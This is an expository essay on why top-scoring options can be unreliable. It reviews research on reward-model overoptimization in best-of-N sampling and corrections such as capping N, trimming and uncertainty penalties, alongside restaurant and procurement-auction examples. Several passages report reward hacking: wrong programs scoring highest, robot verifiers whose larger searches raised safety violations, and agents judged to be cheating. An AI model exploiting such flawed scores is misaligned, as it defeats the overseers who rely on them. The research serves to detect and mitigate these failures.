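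The separation, if it holds, is useful to a visitor deciding whether to trim. Two visitors could agree that the top ten restaurants have a 15% chance of being fraudulent but disagree about excluding them because one dislikes ambiguity more. But the smooth model requires a probability, which a visitor with only an ambiguous suspicion doesn't have. A visitor who can supply one could also use it to re-rank the restaurants, subject to the doubts about Bayesian correction described earlier.

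## What labelled data show about the highest scores

Whether trimming helps depends on the average true value of the highest-scoring options, and a chooser has usually tried very few of those. A visitor who has eaten at 100 randomly chosen restaurants in a city of 1,000 will, on average, have tried one of the ten highest-rated. One meal provides almost no evidence about whether those ten are worse on average than the top hundred. The visitor would learn more by eating at all ten, but would still have only a rough estimate of their average value.

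A visitor who travels a lot can learn more by trying the top few restaurants in each of 500 cities rated by the same site and averaging the results. This yields thousands of observations from the top of a ranking instead of ten, but it works only to the extent that the ratings go wrong in similar ways everywhere. The method is impractical for restaurants but easy to apply to language models, and several groups have done so.

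### Reward models as a test case

The reward models that score a language model's answers for best-of-N learn from people's judgements of such answers. For most questions nobody can say exactly how good an answer is, but a computer can check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions and programming problems with tests. For these questions, true value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so expected true value is the share of correct answers. Each question corresponds to a city, and its answers correspond to the restaurants there.

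One pool of checked answers per question is enough to calculate the result of best-of-N for every N up to the size of the pool. Rank the K answers from the lowest score to the highest, and draw N of them without replacement. The answer in place j wins if it is among the N and the others all come from the j − 1 places below it, which has probability

(j − 1 choose N − 1) / (K choose N)

With four answers (K = 4) and N = 2, these weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 from the lowest-ranked answer to the highest. When N equals K, the top-ranked answer is always selected. Gui and colleagues apply the weights to the share of correct answers at each rank.

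In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton drew attention to this problem, which they called overoptimization. As Kwa and colleagues summarize it, optimizing harder for a small reward model's score eventually lowered true performance. Common tests of reward models are not designed to detect this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), for example, mostly gives a reward model four answers, one of them correct, and counts how often the correct one scores highest. With only four answers per question, few score as high as the typical winner among 64.

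### The tail excess

For their main test, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public data set with 32 answers to each question. Four language models from 2024 wrote the answers. The data set covers five tasks with about 500 questions each: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, short Python programs, and instructions with checkable requirements.

The *tail excess*, A(1/8) − A(1), is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring of the 32, minus the share among all 32, averaged over the questions. Trimming the top eighth helps someone who draws at random from the whole pool exactly when the tail excess is negative, meaning that the top eighth is worse than a random pick. Trimming can still help when the tail excess is positive if someone chooses only among high-scoring answers, because the top eighth may be worse than the others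 in that narrower pool.

Using the same data to find a fault and to measure the benefit of correcting it would bring back the optimizer's curse, because the best-looking of several corrections tends to look better than it is. Gui and colleagues therefore split the questions into two halves, balanced by which language model wrote the answers. If the tail excess in one half is negative, they pick whichever N among 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 gives the most correct answers there. Otherwise they leave N at 32. They measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

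### Six pairs out of 65

The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 pairings of a reward model with a task (13 models, five tasks), all in the programming task. In the other 59, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers did better than the average answer.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Drop in accuracy from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
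| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

When the best N is 1, picking at random beats any use of the score. With Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs is correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program picked at random. Only Eurus-7B shows a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy as N grows. Large models can also give unreliable high scores, as Nemotron does with 340 billion parameters.

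The six reward models scored programs poorly throughout the ranking, not just at the top. Rank accuracy measures how often a score puts a correct answer above a wrong one, and random guessing would achieve 0.5. On programs, four of the models fall below 0.5 and the other two barely exceed it. Checking ordinary pairs of programs would have given warning of the problem.

Plain rank accuracy predicted trouble almost as well as the tail excess did. Choosing N on each half in turn gives 130 tests, and in nine of them the N chosen on one half clearly raised accuracy on the other. When one of these nine was paired at random with one of the other 121, the tail excess was the correct guide to which was riskier 98.3% of the time, and rank accuracy was correct 97.2% of the time. There are too few data to tell which is the better predictor. The spread of the top scores, which requires no labels, was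 correct 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. That fits the earlier argument that scores alone cannot show whether a high score reflects value or error.

A score can rank most options well and still fail among the highest-scoring ones, as happened in the earlier simulations where bad options were noisier. In all six failures in real data, however, the score had low rank accuracy.

The wrong programs that scored near the top looked professional. Compared with other wrong programs, they were about 13% longer, more often free of syntax errors and more likely to include a description of what the function does. Gui and colleagues describe these features but don't claim that they caused the high scores.

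The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between writers. Trimming the top eighth would therefore help with one model's programs and hurt with another's. The six pairs are weak evidence about which pairings of current models would fail.

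Gui and colleagues included a crude scorer based on answer length to check that their method can detect a bad score. The length scorer's tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

### A decline in mathematics

Gui and colleagues also had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school word problems. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with its question and once alone. When answers were scored with their questions, none of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a statistically clear decline as N grew.

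Accuracy eventually fell with one model, Tulu-3 8B, when it scored the competition answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 0.06 lower at N = 256 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.09). The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than the average answer. With the question included, the top-scoring 1% were correct 5.4 points more often than average.

Gui and colleagues conclude that the missing question cannot be the whole cause, because the clear decline disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder or with one from a different problem. They also conclude that the format may matter, since the reward model in the failing version received the answer as a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. The top-scoring answers in that version were shorter than the rest and less likely to contain a final answer that the checker could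 find.

Excluding only a small share of the top scores would not have fixed this. The exact best N was 3. An extra draw matters most near rank N/(N+1), so the value curve must turn down at around the 75th percentile. A chooser who excluded the top 1% and then searched widely would still pick from the falling part of the curve.

On the school problems, the same reward model's rank accuracy was even lower, at 0.569, when it was not given the question, yet accuracy fell by less than 0.002 from its peak. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise reports that one reward model's scores for correct and wrong answers to such problems overlap substantially. Overlap makes a score less useful, but it does not by itself make the highest-scoring answers worse than the rest.

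### Capping N compared with trimming

On the six affected pairs, limiting N in the way described raised accuracy on the held-out halves by an average of 0.092. Averaged over all 65 pairs, the gain was 0.0085 (6 × 0.092 / 65). The six-pair average is probably a little too high, because the researchers identified those pairs from the full data, including the halves used to measure the gain. Four of the six gains, those for Eurus-7B, Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, remained clear after correcting for the number of tests.

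Capping N and trimming both make the highest-scoring options less likely to win. Trimming excludes them and leaves N unchanged, while a cap keeps every option eligible but makes the search less selective. An answer in the top 1% wins 27.5% of the time at N = 32 and 2% of the time at N = 2. At N = 1, the score has no effect on the choice.

A chooser who knew the value curve exactly could always do at least as well by trimming as by using best-of-N. The expected true value under best-of-N is a weighted average of the curve, so the curve is at least that high at some rank. The chooser could exclude every option above that rank and take the highest scorer left.

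Gui and colleagues did not test trimming, but we can use their figures for Starling-7B to compare trimming with capping N. The best cap is N = 1, which yields an average program. By the condition for trimming, excluding the top four programs and drawing at random from the other 28 would add a further 0.157/7, or about 2.2 percentage points.

In practice the chooser has to estimate the curve, and trimming at its apparent peak takes more data to do reliably than choosing a cap. Half of a task is about 250 questions, so the measured accuracy at any one place in the ranking has a standard error of about 0.03. Even if all 32 places were equally good and their errors independent, the best-looking place would appear about 0.06 better than the average. A lucky result at one place has less influence on the choice of cap, because the measured accuracy for each cap is an average over many places and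 there were only eight caps to choose from.

### What a finite pool cannot show

A fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can affect best-of-N only when the winner comes from that fraction. For a fault in the top 0.1%, the largest possible change in expected true value is 3% of the range of true values at N = 32, 63% at N = 1,000 and over 99% at N = 5,000. The fault has almost no visible effect until N is near 1/δ.

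Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite pool cannot guarantee that accuracy will keep rising beyond the pool's size. For any value curve and any pool size K, another curve gives almost the same results for every N up to K, but under that curve best-of-N eventually does no better than a random pick. They construct the second curve by setting the value of a tiny top-scoring share to the overall average. The smaller the share, the larger N can get before the two curves give clearly different results.

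The rare heavy-tailed errors described earlier can go undetected in the same way. Halving their share doubles the range of N over which the fault is guaranteed to go undetected.

Adding more questions helps less than one might expect. In PPE, 512 questions with 32 answers each give 16,384 answers, of which about 16 belong to the top 0.1% for their question. Nobody can identify those 16, because a pool of 32 shows only that its top answer scored higher than the other 31. If all 16 were wrong instead of right, the accuracy of the top-scoring answers would drop by about 3 percentage points, and the standard error of that accuracy is about 2 points.

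The same limit applies to a chooser who never compares more than 32 options, since a hidden fault in the top 0.1% can lower that chooser's expected value by at most 3% of the range. The risk is greater for someone who tests a score on pools of 32 and then uses it to choose among thousands. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. A test on pools of 32 also cannot justify excluding the top 0.1%, because it does not estimate the value of those options separately.

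### Larger searches and other tasks

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a much larger pool of 10,000 answers to each problem, across 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Six reward models scored the answers. Most of the problems were mathematical, and some were programming tasks. For the four reward models with full figures, average accuracy was higher at N = 8,192 than at any smaller N tested. For the best of the four, it rose from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192.

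That average includes a subset of problems, labelled by Yano and colleagues as reward hacking, on which accuracy with the same reward model fell from 16% to 5%. The drop is less alarming than it looks because they classified the problems by whether a decline occurred, so the subset was bound to show one. At N = 8,192, the same answer also scores highest in most draws from a pool of 10,000, so the result for any one problem depends largely on whether that answer happens to be right.

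Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that needs no labels and stops drawing answers when the pattern of scores suggests that drawing more would do harm. At N = 8,192, it raised accuracy on the affected problems by 2 to 6 percentage points, but changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points for three of the four reward models and by 0.7 points for the fourth. As with the caps on PPE, most of the benefit came from a minority of cases.

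Declines also occur outside code. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, increased N to 1,024 on two sets of mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. As N grew, the accuracy of best-of-N typically rose at first and then lost some of that gain. Most of their reward models are older than the four in Gui and colleagues' mathematics test, and their maximum N was four times as high. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

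*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robots that choose, from N candidate actions, the one an imperfect verifier scores highest. In one group of safety tasks, the rate of safe success fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The paper singled out this group because the effect was strong there, so the result is evidence that a larger N can make outcomes worse, but not of how often it does. With a perfect verifier, a larger N raised the rate of safe completion across all 60 test cases from 43.8% to 49.8%.

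*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) found no such problem in AI agents that choose among N candidates at each step of a task. A judge classed only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts as cheating, including nine at N = 4 and four at N = 8. But N never exceeded 8, so the test shows little about the very top of the ranking.

### The tails of actual reward models

No pool reaches the end of the ranking, so another approach is to measure the shape of the tail and extrapolate. When true values are bounded and errors are independent, the tail of the error distribution determines whether extreme scores remain informative. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling-7B. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each model, and also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with Starling-7B.

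The small model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling-7B's scores for the Llama texts. Starling-7B's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts, because nobody would choose among random strings in practice.

A direct search for text that Starling-7B would score highly found a string that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary Llama output. Llama would produce that string with a probability of about e^(−1340), so best-of-N would in practice never find it. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so higher scores may exist.

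These measurements are of scores, not errors, but Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, since such scores are unlikely to be the sum of two heavy-tailed parts. However, light tails guarantee good results only if errors are independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between the two explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true performance decline.

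The Starling-7B reward model's scores looked light-tailed on ordinary text, but the program it scored highest out of 32 was 16.5 percentage points worse than a random one. Checking only the tail of its scores would not have revealed this problem.

Hsu and colleagues estimated tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they ranged from light to heavy. They call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. This is a different property from the one that makes extreme scores uninformative, so their estimates do not contradict those of Kwa and colleagues.

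Yano and colleagues measured the scores of correct and wrong answers separately, which is closer to what a chooser needs. Across 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers, correct answers always had the higher average score, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The restaurant example has the same pattern, with steady kitchens in the good restaurants and erratic ones in the bad. If scores were exactly normal, the larger variance would make wrong answers outnumber correct ones above some high enough score.

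How soon depends on the gap between the averages compared with the difference in spread. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and s.d. of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of wrong answers. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

By their figures, this is about 20 for the reward model RAMO on school problems and around a million for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model on competition problems. Both estimates are rough, because the figures pool problems of different difficulty and the formula assumes normal tails far beyond the bulk of the data. Even so, someone choosing among a hundred answers would have some reason to distrust the top scorer in the first case and almost none in the second.

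## Other corrections compared with exclusion

Instead of excluding the top restaurants, a visitor with good evidence that a site's highest ratings are misleading could adjust the scores for their unreliability, treat the top restaurants as tied, look up fewer restaurants, or check the top ones before booking. Unlike exclusion, these corrections leave some chance of choosing a top restaurant that really is good. The options also differ in how much the visitor has to know.

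### Nine rules on one list

Here are eight restaurants from a city where true values average 5 with an s.d. of 2, and both true values and errors are normal:

| Restaurant | Score | Error s.d. | Posterior mean | Score minus 2 s.d.s | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 | 4 | 5.96 | 1.8 | 4 |
| B | 9.5 | 1 | 8.60 | 7.5 | 8.5 if honest, 2 if bought |
| C | 9.2 | 4 | 5.84 | 1.2 | 5 |
| D | 8.7 | 0.5 | 8.48 | 7.7 | 8 |
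| E | 8.4 | 1 | 7.72 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| F | 8.0 | 2 | 6.50 | 4.0 | 7 |
| G | 6.0 | 1 | 5.80 | 4.0 | 6 |
| H | 4.0 | 1 | 4.20 | 2.0 | 4 |

If the error in a score has standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is 5 + (score − 5) × 4/(4 + σ²). The visitor sees every column except the last. A and C have few reviews, and B has many. Either B's reviews are genuine and it is worth 8.5, or its owner bought them and it is worth 2, and the visitor can't tell which from anything on the site.

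| Rule | Choice | Value if B is honest | Value if B bought its reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | A | 4 | 4 |
| Exclude the top one | B | 8.5 | 2 |
| Exclude the top three | D | 8 | 8 |
| Highest posterior mean | B | 8.5 | 2 |
| Highest lower bound (2 s.d.s) | D | 8 | 8 |
| Cap scores at 8.7 | A, B, C or D at random | 6.38 | 4.75 |
| Draw with weights equal to score minus 8 | A to E, most often A | 6.17 | 4.43 |
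| Best of two random restaurants | any except H | 6.38 | 4.98 |
| Inspect from the top until one is worth at least 7.5 | B or D | 8.5, after two inspections | 8, after four |

This list was designed to make the rules give different results, so it can't show how often each rule does best. Excluding the top three does well in both cases, but only because three is the right number to exclude here. A visitor who excludes only A chooses B, whatever B is worth.

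### Posterior means

Ranking by posterior mean requires the standard deviation of each score's error and the spread of true values in the city, but it can separate B from A and C, which exclusion by rank cannot do. It can also select an option with a misleading score when the alternatives are worse. If only C and H have a free table, a visitor who has excluded the top three ends up at H, worth 4, while one who ranks by posterior mean chooses C, worth 5.

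The earlier result on calibrated scores implies that no exclusion rule can beat posterior means that reflect everything the visitor knows. The posterior means in the table fail when B bought its reviews because the formula doesn't account for fraud. Suppose the visitor thinks that any restaurant rated above 9 has a 5% chance of having bought its reviews, and that a restaurant that did so is worth 2. B's posterior mean then falls to 0.95 × 8.6 + 0.05 × 2 = 8.27, and the visitor chooses D at 8.48. Any chance of fraud above about 2% would lead to the same choice, because D's posterior mean is only 0.12 below B's original 8.6.

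If the visitor knows only ranks, the posterior means are the value curve itself, and estimating it requires true values for some options.

### Lower bounds, and a penalty for unfamiliar answers

A lower confidence bound is an option's score minus a multiple of the standard deviation of its error. Calculating it requires those standard deviations but not the spread of true values. Picking the option with the highest bound is the maxmin choice when each score has its own error limit. This can mean passing over a sound top option for one that is slightly worse but more certain. The visitor picks B with a multiple of 1 but D with a multiple of 2, and picking D loses half a point if B is honest.

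The lower-bound rule avoids B, with its bought reviews, only because D's score is even more reliable than B's. If B's owner had bought enough reviews to bring the apparent error s.d. down to 0.5, B's lower bound would be 8.5 and the visitor would go there. A restaurant without reviews has a posterior mean of 5, so ranking by posterior mean can select it over poor rivals, but the lower-bound rule never does because the restaurant has no finite lower bound.

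Language-model answers don't come with an error s.d., so a chooser must estimate how uncertain each score is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use an answer's unfamiliarity as the estimate. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network's error is small for answers like those it has seen and large for unusual ones, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the score. Training uses ordinary answers from the language model and needs no correctness labels.

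They trained the penalty on school word problems only, then tested it on those and on two harder sets. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

| Problems | Score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

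The combination performs best on the school problems. On the harder sets, the score does so badly that the penalty works better without it, and no lower bound built around such a score can fully correct for its errors.

Two examples show how much the penalty can differ from trimming. A long, wrong answer that ignored the required format scored highest among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, a short correct answer rose from 976th place to first. Excluding the top 1%, or even the top half, would not have selected that answer. However, the penalty measures whether an answer looks typical, not whether it is right, so it would also demote a brilliant but unusual answer. Yu and colleagues observe that it favours answers in the expected format, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

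How well the penalty works also depends on details that are hard to judge in advance. Larger predictor networks reproduced the representations more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they reproduced those accurately too. When the network had to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy on the school problems at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Yu and colleagues prove that their rule beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with N, but only in a simplified linear setting under strong assumptions.

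### Making the top options tie

If the site showed every rating above 8.7 as 8.7, the visitor would have to choose among A, B, C and D at random. Capping the score turns a visitor who takes the top scorer into a quantilizer. This requires only ranks and a cutoff, and a sound top option still has the same chance of being chosen as the others in the tie.

Suppose a visitor who would otherwise take the top scorer distrusts the top share t of options. Treating those options as tied and picking one at random yields their average value, A(t). Excluding them yields the value of the next-highest-rated option, so exclusion is better exactly when that option is worth more than the average of those above it. In the list, a tie among A, B and C is worth 5.83 if B is honest, and D is worth 8. If the distrust were mistaken and A, B and C were each worth 9, the tie would yield 9 and exclusion would yield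 8.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same rule from a different goal. They judge a choice by its *win rate*, the probability that it is truly better than a random draw from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. They maximize the average score minus a heavy penalty for making any option more than M times as likely as in the base distribution. The solution is an even draw from the top 1/M. In practice, the chooser draws N options and picks at random from the best N/M of them.

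Let e be the share of random pairs that the score puts in the wrong order. Compared with any target distribution, the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

M × e + X(M) + 1/N

where X(M) is the amount of the target's probability that exceeds M times the base probability. Increasing N can only improve this guarantee. Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, but with N in place of M, up to logarithmic factors, so too large an N makes it worse.

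Sriraman and Block also prove that no rule can improve on the guarantee of a well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor. They expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless the chooser wants to increase N freely, because their rule still requires tuning M. The even draw has an advantage when extra options are easy to generate. If the score is perfect, the best of 10 has a win rate of 91%, compared with about 95% for a random pick from the top 100 of 1,000. Neither rule makes any option more than about ten times as likely as in the base distribution.

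These results do not carry over to expected true value. Win rate measures only which option is better, so a restaurant worth 2 and one that poisons its guests have the same win rate if each is the worst in town. It ignores the size of the loss, which largely determines whether exclusion raises expected true value. Sriraman and Block show that a score with few ordering mistakes can still lead to a large loss of expected value.

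### Weights that rise with the score

The weighted draw in the table uses the rule of Huang and colleagues, with a threshold of 8. A tuning parameter, β, sets the threshold so that the amounts by which scores exceed it average β over the base distribution. For the eight restaurants, these excesses add up to 5.6, so β is 0.7. A larger β lowers the threshold and spreads the draw more widely. The rule needs the actual scores because the excesses can't be calculated from ranks alone, and it favours sound and unsound top options equally.

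Its advantage is that it separates how many options to examine from how far to trust the score. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores and let C measure how concentrated the target distribution is, with C = 100 for an even draw from the best 1%. The shortfall in expected true value is then at most a constant times

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β

once N is large enough for the chosen β. N does not appear in the formula, so further search cannot worsen the guarantee. The actual result can still decline with N if it starts out better than the guarantee. The best β is ε/√C, and a chooser rarely knows either number.

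Huang and colleagues compared their rule with best-of-N at N = 8,192 in tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini, using three problem sets and four reward models. Their rule had the higher average accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations, but only one difference was clearly larger than the margin of error. In that combination, accuracy on school word problems was 5.6% lower than a random answer's with best-of-N and 0.9% higher with their rule. The comparison favours their rule, since they chose the best β for it but left N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect the results are close because the answers are either right or wrong, in which case well-tuned best-of-N has nearly the same guarantee.

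Best-of-Tails, a method from Hsu and colleagues, adjusts the degree of caution for each question by estimating how tightly the top √N scores cluster near the maximum. If few scores are close to the maximum, it weights answers exponentially by score, which strongly favours the top ones. If many are, it moves towards weights that rise linearly with score. In their tests, it was more accurate than purely linear weights and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N.

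Their linear weights have no adjustable threshold, unlike those of Huang and colleagues, and this makes them very conservative. Applied to the eight restaurants, they would never make A more than 1.23 times as likely as in a random draw. This may partly explain why linear weights stopped improving early in their comparison. Hsu and colleagues warn that the tail estimate is noisy below about 50 answers and that scores with several clusters can distort it. Because the method uses only scores, it would treat the list the same way whether or not B bought its reviews.

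### Searching less

A chooser who uses best-of-N can reduce N instead of correcting the scores. In the list with an honest B, a random restaurant is worth 6.25 on average, the highest-scoring of two is worth 6.38, and the highest-scoring of three is worth 6.05. Once the chooser has settled on N, they need only the options' ranks, and they can still pick a sound top option.

Khalaf and colleagues use an algorithm called HedgeTune to choose N, the number of options to search. It takes a sample of options with both scores and true values, converts the scores to ranks, and finds the N at which a small increase would no longer raise expected true value. The held-out caps on N described earlier serve the same purpose. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which draws N options and picks one with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. The steepness of that rise is right when rank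 and true value are uncorrelated among the options the rule would pick. If they are still positively correlated, a steeper rise does better.

Khalaf and colleagues add a variant, Best-of-Poisson, that draws a random number of options, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. The average number of options can take any value from 1 upwards, so a chooser can search a little more than "best of one" without going to "best of two". All three versions may stop at the wrong point if expected true value changes direction more than once as search increases, as in the earlier counterexample.

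One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a score made exact except in a top slice, where true value fell as the score rose. When that slice was the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned steepness achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

Gui and colleagues prove that when the value curve has a single peak, the chooser can stop at the first N where one more draw no longer helps. They advise choosing N only after plotting the logarithm of the share of low-value options that score above each level. If the errors are independent of true value, the slope at high scores indicates whether extreme scores stay informative. Both steps require labels. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't. They fit two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the one with the higher mean contains the correct answers. They then estimate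 the N at which the top-scoring wrong answers will match the top-scoring correct ones. If a reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, that assumption reverses the two groups.

### Looking before choosing

Inspection requires no theory of the errors, but it costs something. Suppose the top scorer is worth a if sound and a − L if defective, the probability of a defect is p, and the next option is worth b, which lies between the two. A visitor who checks the top scorer at cost c, and moves on if it is defective, gets

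(1 − p) × a + p × b − c

Checking the top scorer beats excluding it when (1 − p) × (a − b) > c, and beats taking it unchecked when p × (b − a + L) > c. In the earlier normal example with 100 options, the top scorer is worth about 0.25 more than the runner-up. With L = 10 and p = 10%, checking is better than exclusion if it costs less than 0.225, and better than taking the top scorer unchecked if it costs less than 0.975. Between those two costs, the visitor should exclude the top scorer without checking it.

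An inspection that misses half of the defects leaves the visitor in this example about 0.26 worse off than excluding the top scorer would, even when the inspection is free. Inspection beats exclusion only if it misses fewer than about 23% of defects. Someone who checks a restaurant by reading the same reviews that produced its rating will probably miss more than that.

In the list, a visitor who inspects from the top finds B after two checks if B's reviews are genuine, and otherwise finds D after four. Compared with excluding the top three, this gains half a point if the visitor finds B and nothing if the visitor finds D. If there is a 20% chance that B bought its reviews, inspection is worthwhile only when the effort of each check is equivalent to losing less than about 0.17 points.

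### Where exclusion still wins

Exclusion does best when the visitor knows only the ranking, the fault is confined to its top slice, and there are plenty of good options just below. Suppose an option's true value equals its rank up to the 95th percentile and then falls steadily to 0 at the very top:

| Rule | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 0.28 |
| Best-of-N with the best N, which is 6 | 0.72 |
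| Random draw from the best top share, about 22% | 0.78 |
| Exclude the top 5%, then best of 64 | 0.94 |
| Draw 64 and take the one with the highest posterior mean | 0.94 |

Searching less and making the top options tie both avoid some of the bad options, but they also give up many of the good ones just below, which exclusion can keep. Here exclusion even does as well as using the posterior means, though it requires knowing only where the value curve turns down rather than the whole curve.

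That point is often hard to find, but excluding too little lowers the expected value much more than excluding too much. If there is no fault, excluding the top 5% lowers the expected value of the best of 64 only from 0.98 to 0.94. If the fault begins at the 90th percentile instead of the 95th, excluding 5% yields 0.58, while excluding 10% would yield 0.89. A larger cut is therefore safer, as long as value declines gently below it. In the list of eight restaurants, excluding four instead of three loses half a point and excluding five loses a full point, but excluding six leaves the visitor with G, worth 6.

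## When the ranked parties respond to the cutoff

The comparisons so far assume that excluding the top options leaves all the scores as they were. That may not hold when the ranked parties can influence their own scores. In the city with the bought reviews, the ten best-rated restaurants were worth 2 and the next ninety 5, so excluding the top ten raised the value of a draw from the top hundred from 4.7 to 5. Suppose the ratings site now hides its ten highest-rated restaurants from everyone. The owners who buy reviews respond by buying slightly fewer, and land in places 11 to 20. Ten honest restaurants move up into the top ten, where nobody can see them. A draw from places 11 to 100 is then worth

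(10 × 2 + 80 × 5) / 90 ≈ 4.67

which is slightly less than the 4.7 a visitor would get with no exclusion at all.

The full effect of an exclusion therefore has two parts:

change = [R − A(q)] + [R′ − R]

As before, A(q) is the average value of the whole pool, and R is the average of what remains after trimming if the scores stay the same. R′ is the average of what remains once the owners have responded. The total effect of trimming, R′ − A(q), is the sum of R − A(q), which is 0.30 here, and R′ − R, which is −0.33. Data from before the exclusion can estimate only the first part, so the estimated benefit is reliable only if the cutoff does not change how the ranked parties produce their scores. This condition holds for a single visitor who quietly skips the top ten, because no owner will change tactics over one customer, but it may not hold for a government that writes its cutoff into law.

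### Why the lowest price is suspect

Several countries have written such a cutoff into their public procurement rules. An authority that wants a road repaired announces a reserve price, the most it will pay, and firms submit sealed bids. In Italy each bid is a discount on the reserve price. The discount is the score, and the true value is what the authority gets for its money after any overruns, delays or default. In a first-price auction, the firm with the highest discount wins and does the job at the price it offered.

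The highest discount may come from the most efficient firm or from the least reliable one. Suppose a job is equally likely to cost 80 or 120, and nobody will know which until work begins. A firm that will finish the job either way needs a price of at least 100. A firm that can walk away without penalty if the cost turns out to be 120 breaks even at 80, so it can underbid the first firm without being any more efficient. *When the Highest Bidder Loses the Auction* (Decarolis, 2009) concludes that first-price auctions favour the bidders who lose least by breaking their promises, and that these bidders are also the most likely to default. The risk of default is therefore a hidden defect that raises the score, like the penalties on unethical strategies described earlier.

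After a 1994 reform, Italy used first-price auctions, and unreliable contractors systematically bid too low. The government first demanded larger deposits from firms that won with very high discounts, and by the end of the decade it had settled on a rule that automatically excludes the highest discounts.

### The Italian rule, step by step

Conley and Decarolis (2016), in *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions*, illustrate this rule, the *average-bid auction*, with fifty firms that offer discounts of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 50%:

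1. The authority sets aside the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of the discounts. These are the offers of 1% to 5% and of 46% to 50%.
2. It averages the rest, which gives 25.5%.
3. It averages those of the remaining discounts that are above 25.5%, namely 26% to 45%. The result, 35.5%, is the cutoff.
4. The highest discount strictly below the cutoff wins. This is 35%, so the authority pays 65% of the reserve price.

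In a first-price auction with the same bids, the firm offering 50% would win. The Italian rule excludes the fifteen highest discounts, or the top 30%, and selects the highest remaining discount. This is ordinary trimming for a chooser who always takes the top scorer, except that the bids determine the cutoff. The low discounts set aside in the first step can still win.

### Aiming at the average

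Firms that know the rule have no reason to submit those fifty bids. *Bid Average Methods in Procurement* (Albano, Bianchi and Spagnolo, 2006) begins with a simpler version, used in Florida, in which the bid closest to the average wins. Suppose three firms have costs of 60, 70 and 80, the reserve price is 100, and all three bid 95. If the lowest-cost firm cuts its bid to 86, the average drops to 92. Its bid is then 6 away from the average while the other two are 3 away, so it loses. A firm that changes its bid alone, in either direction, always ends up twice as far from the average as the other two.

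Any common price between 80 and 100 is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its own bid, and the firms earn most at the highest one. The firm with the lowest cost wins only a third of the time. The buyer cannot infer its cost from its bid, because every firm bids what it expects the others to bid. A buyer who trims this ranking chooses at random and pays close to the maximum price.

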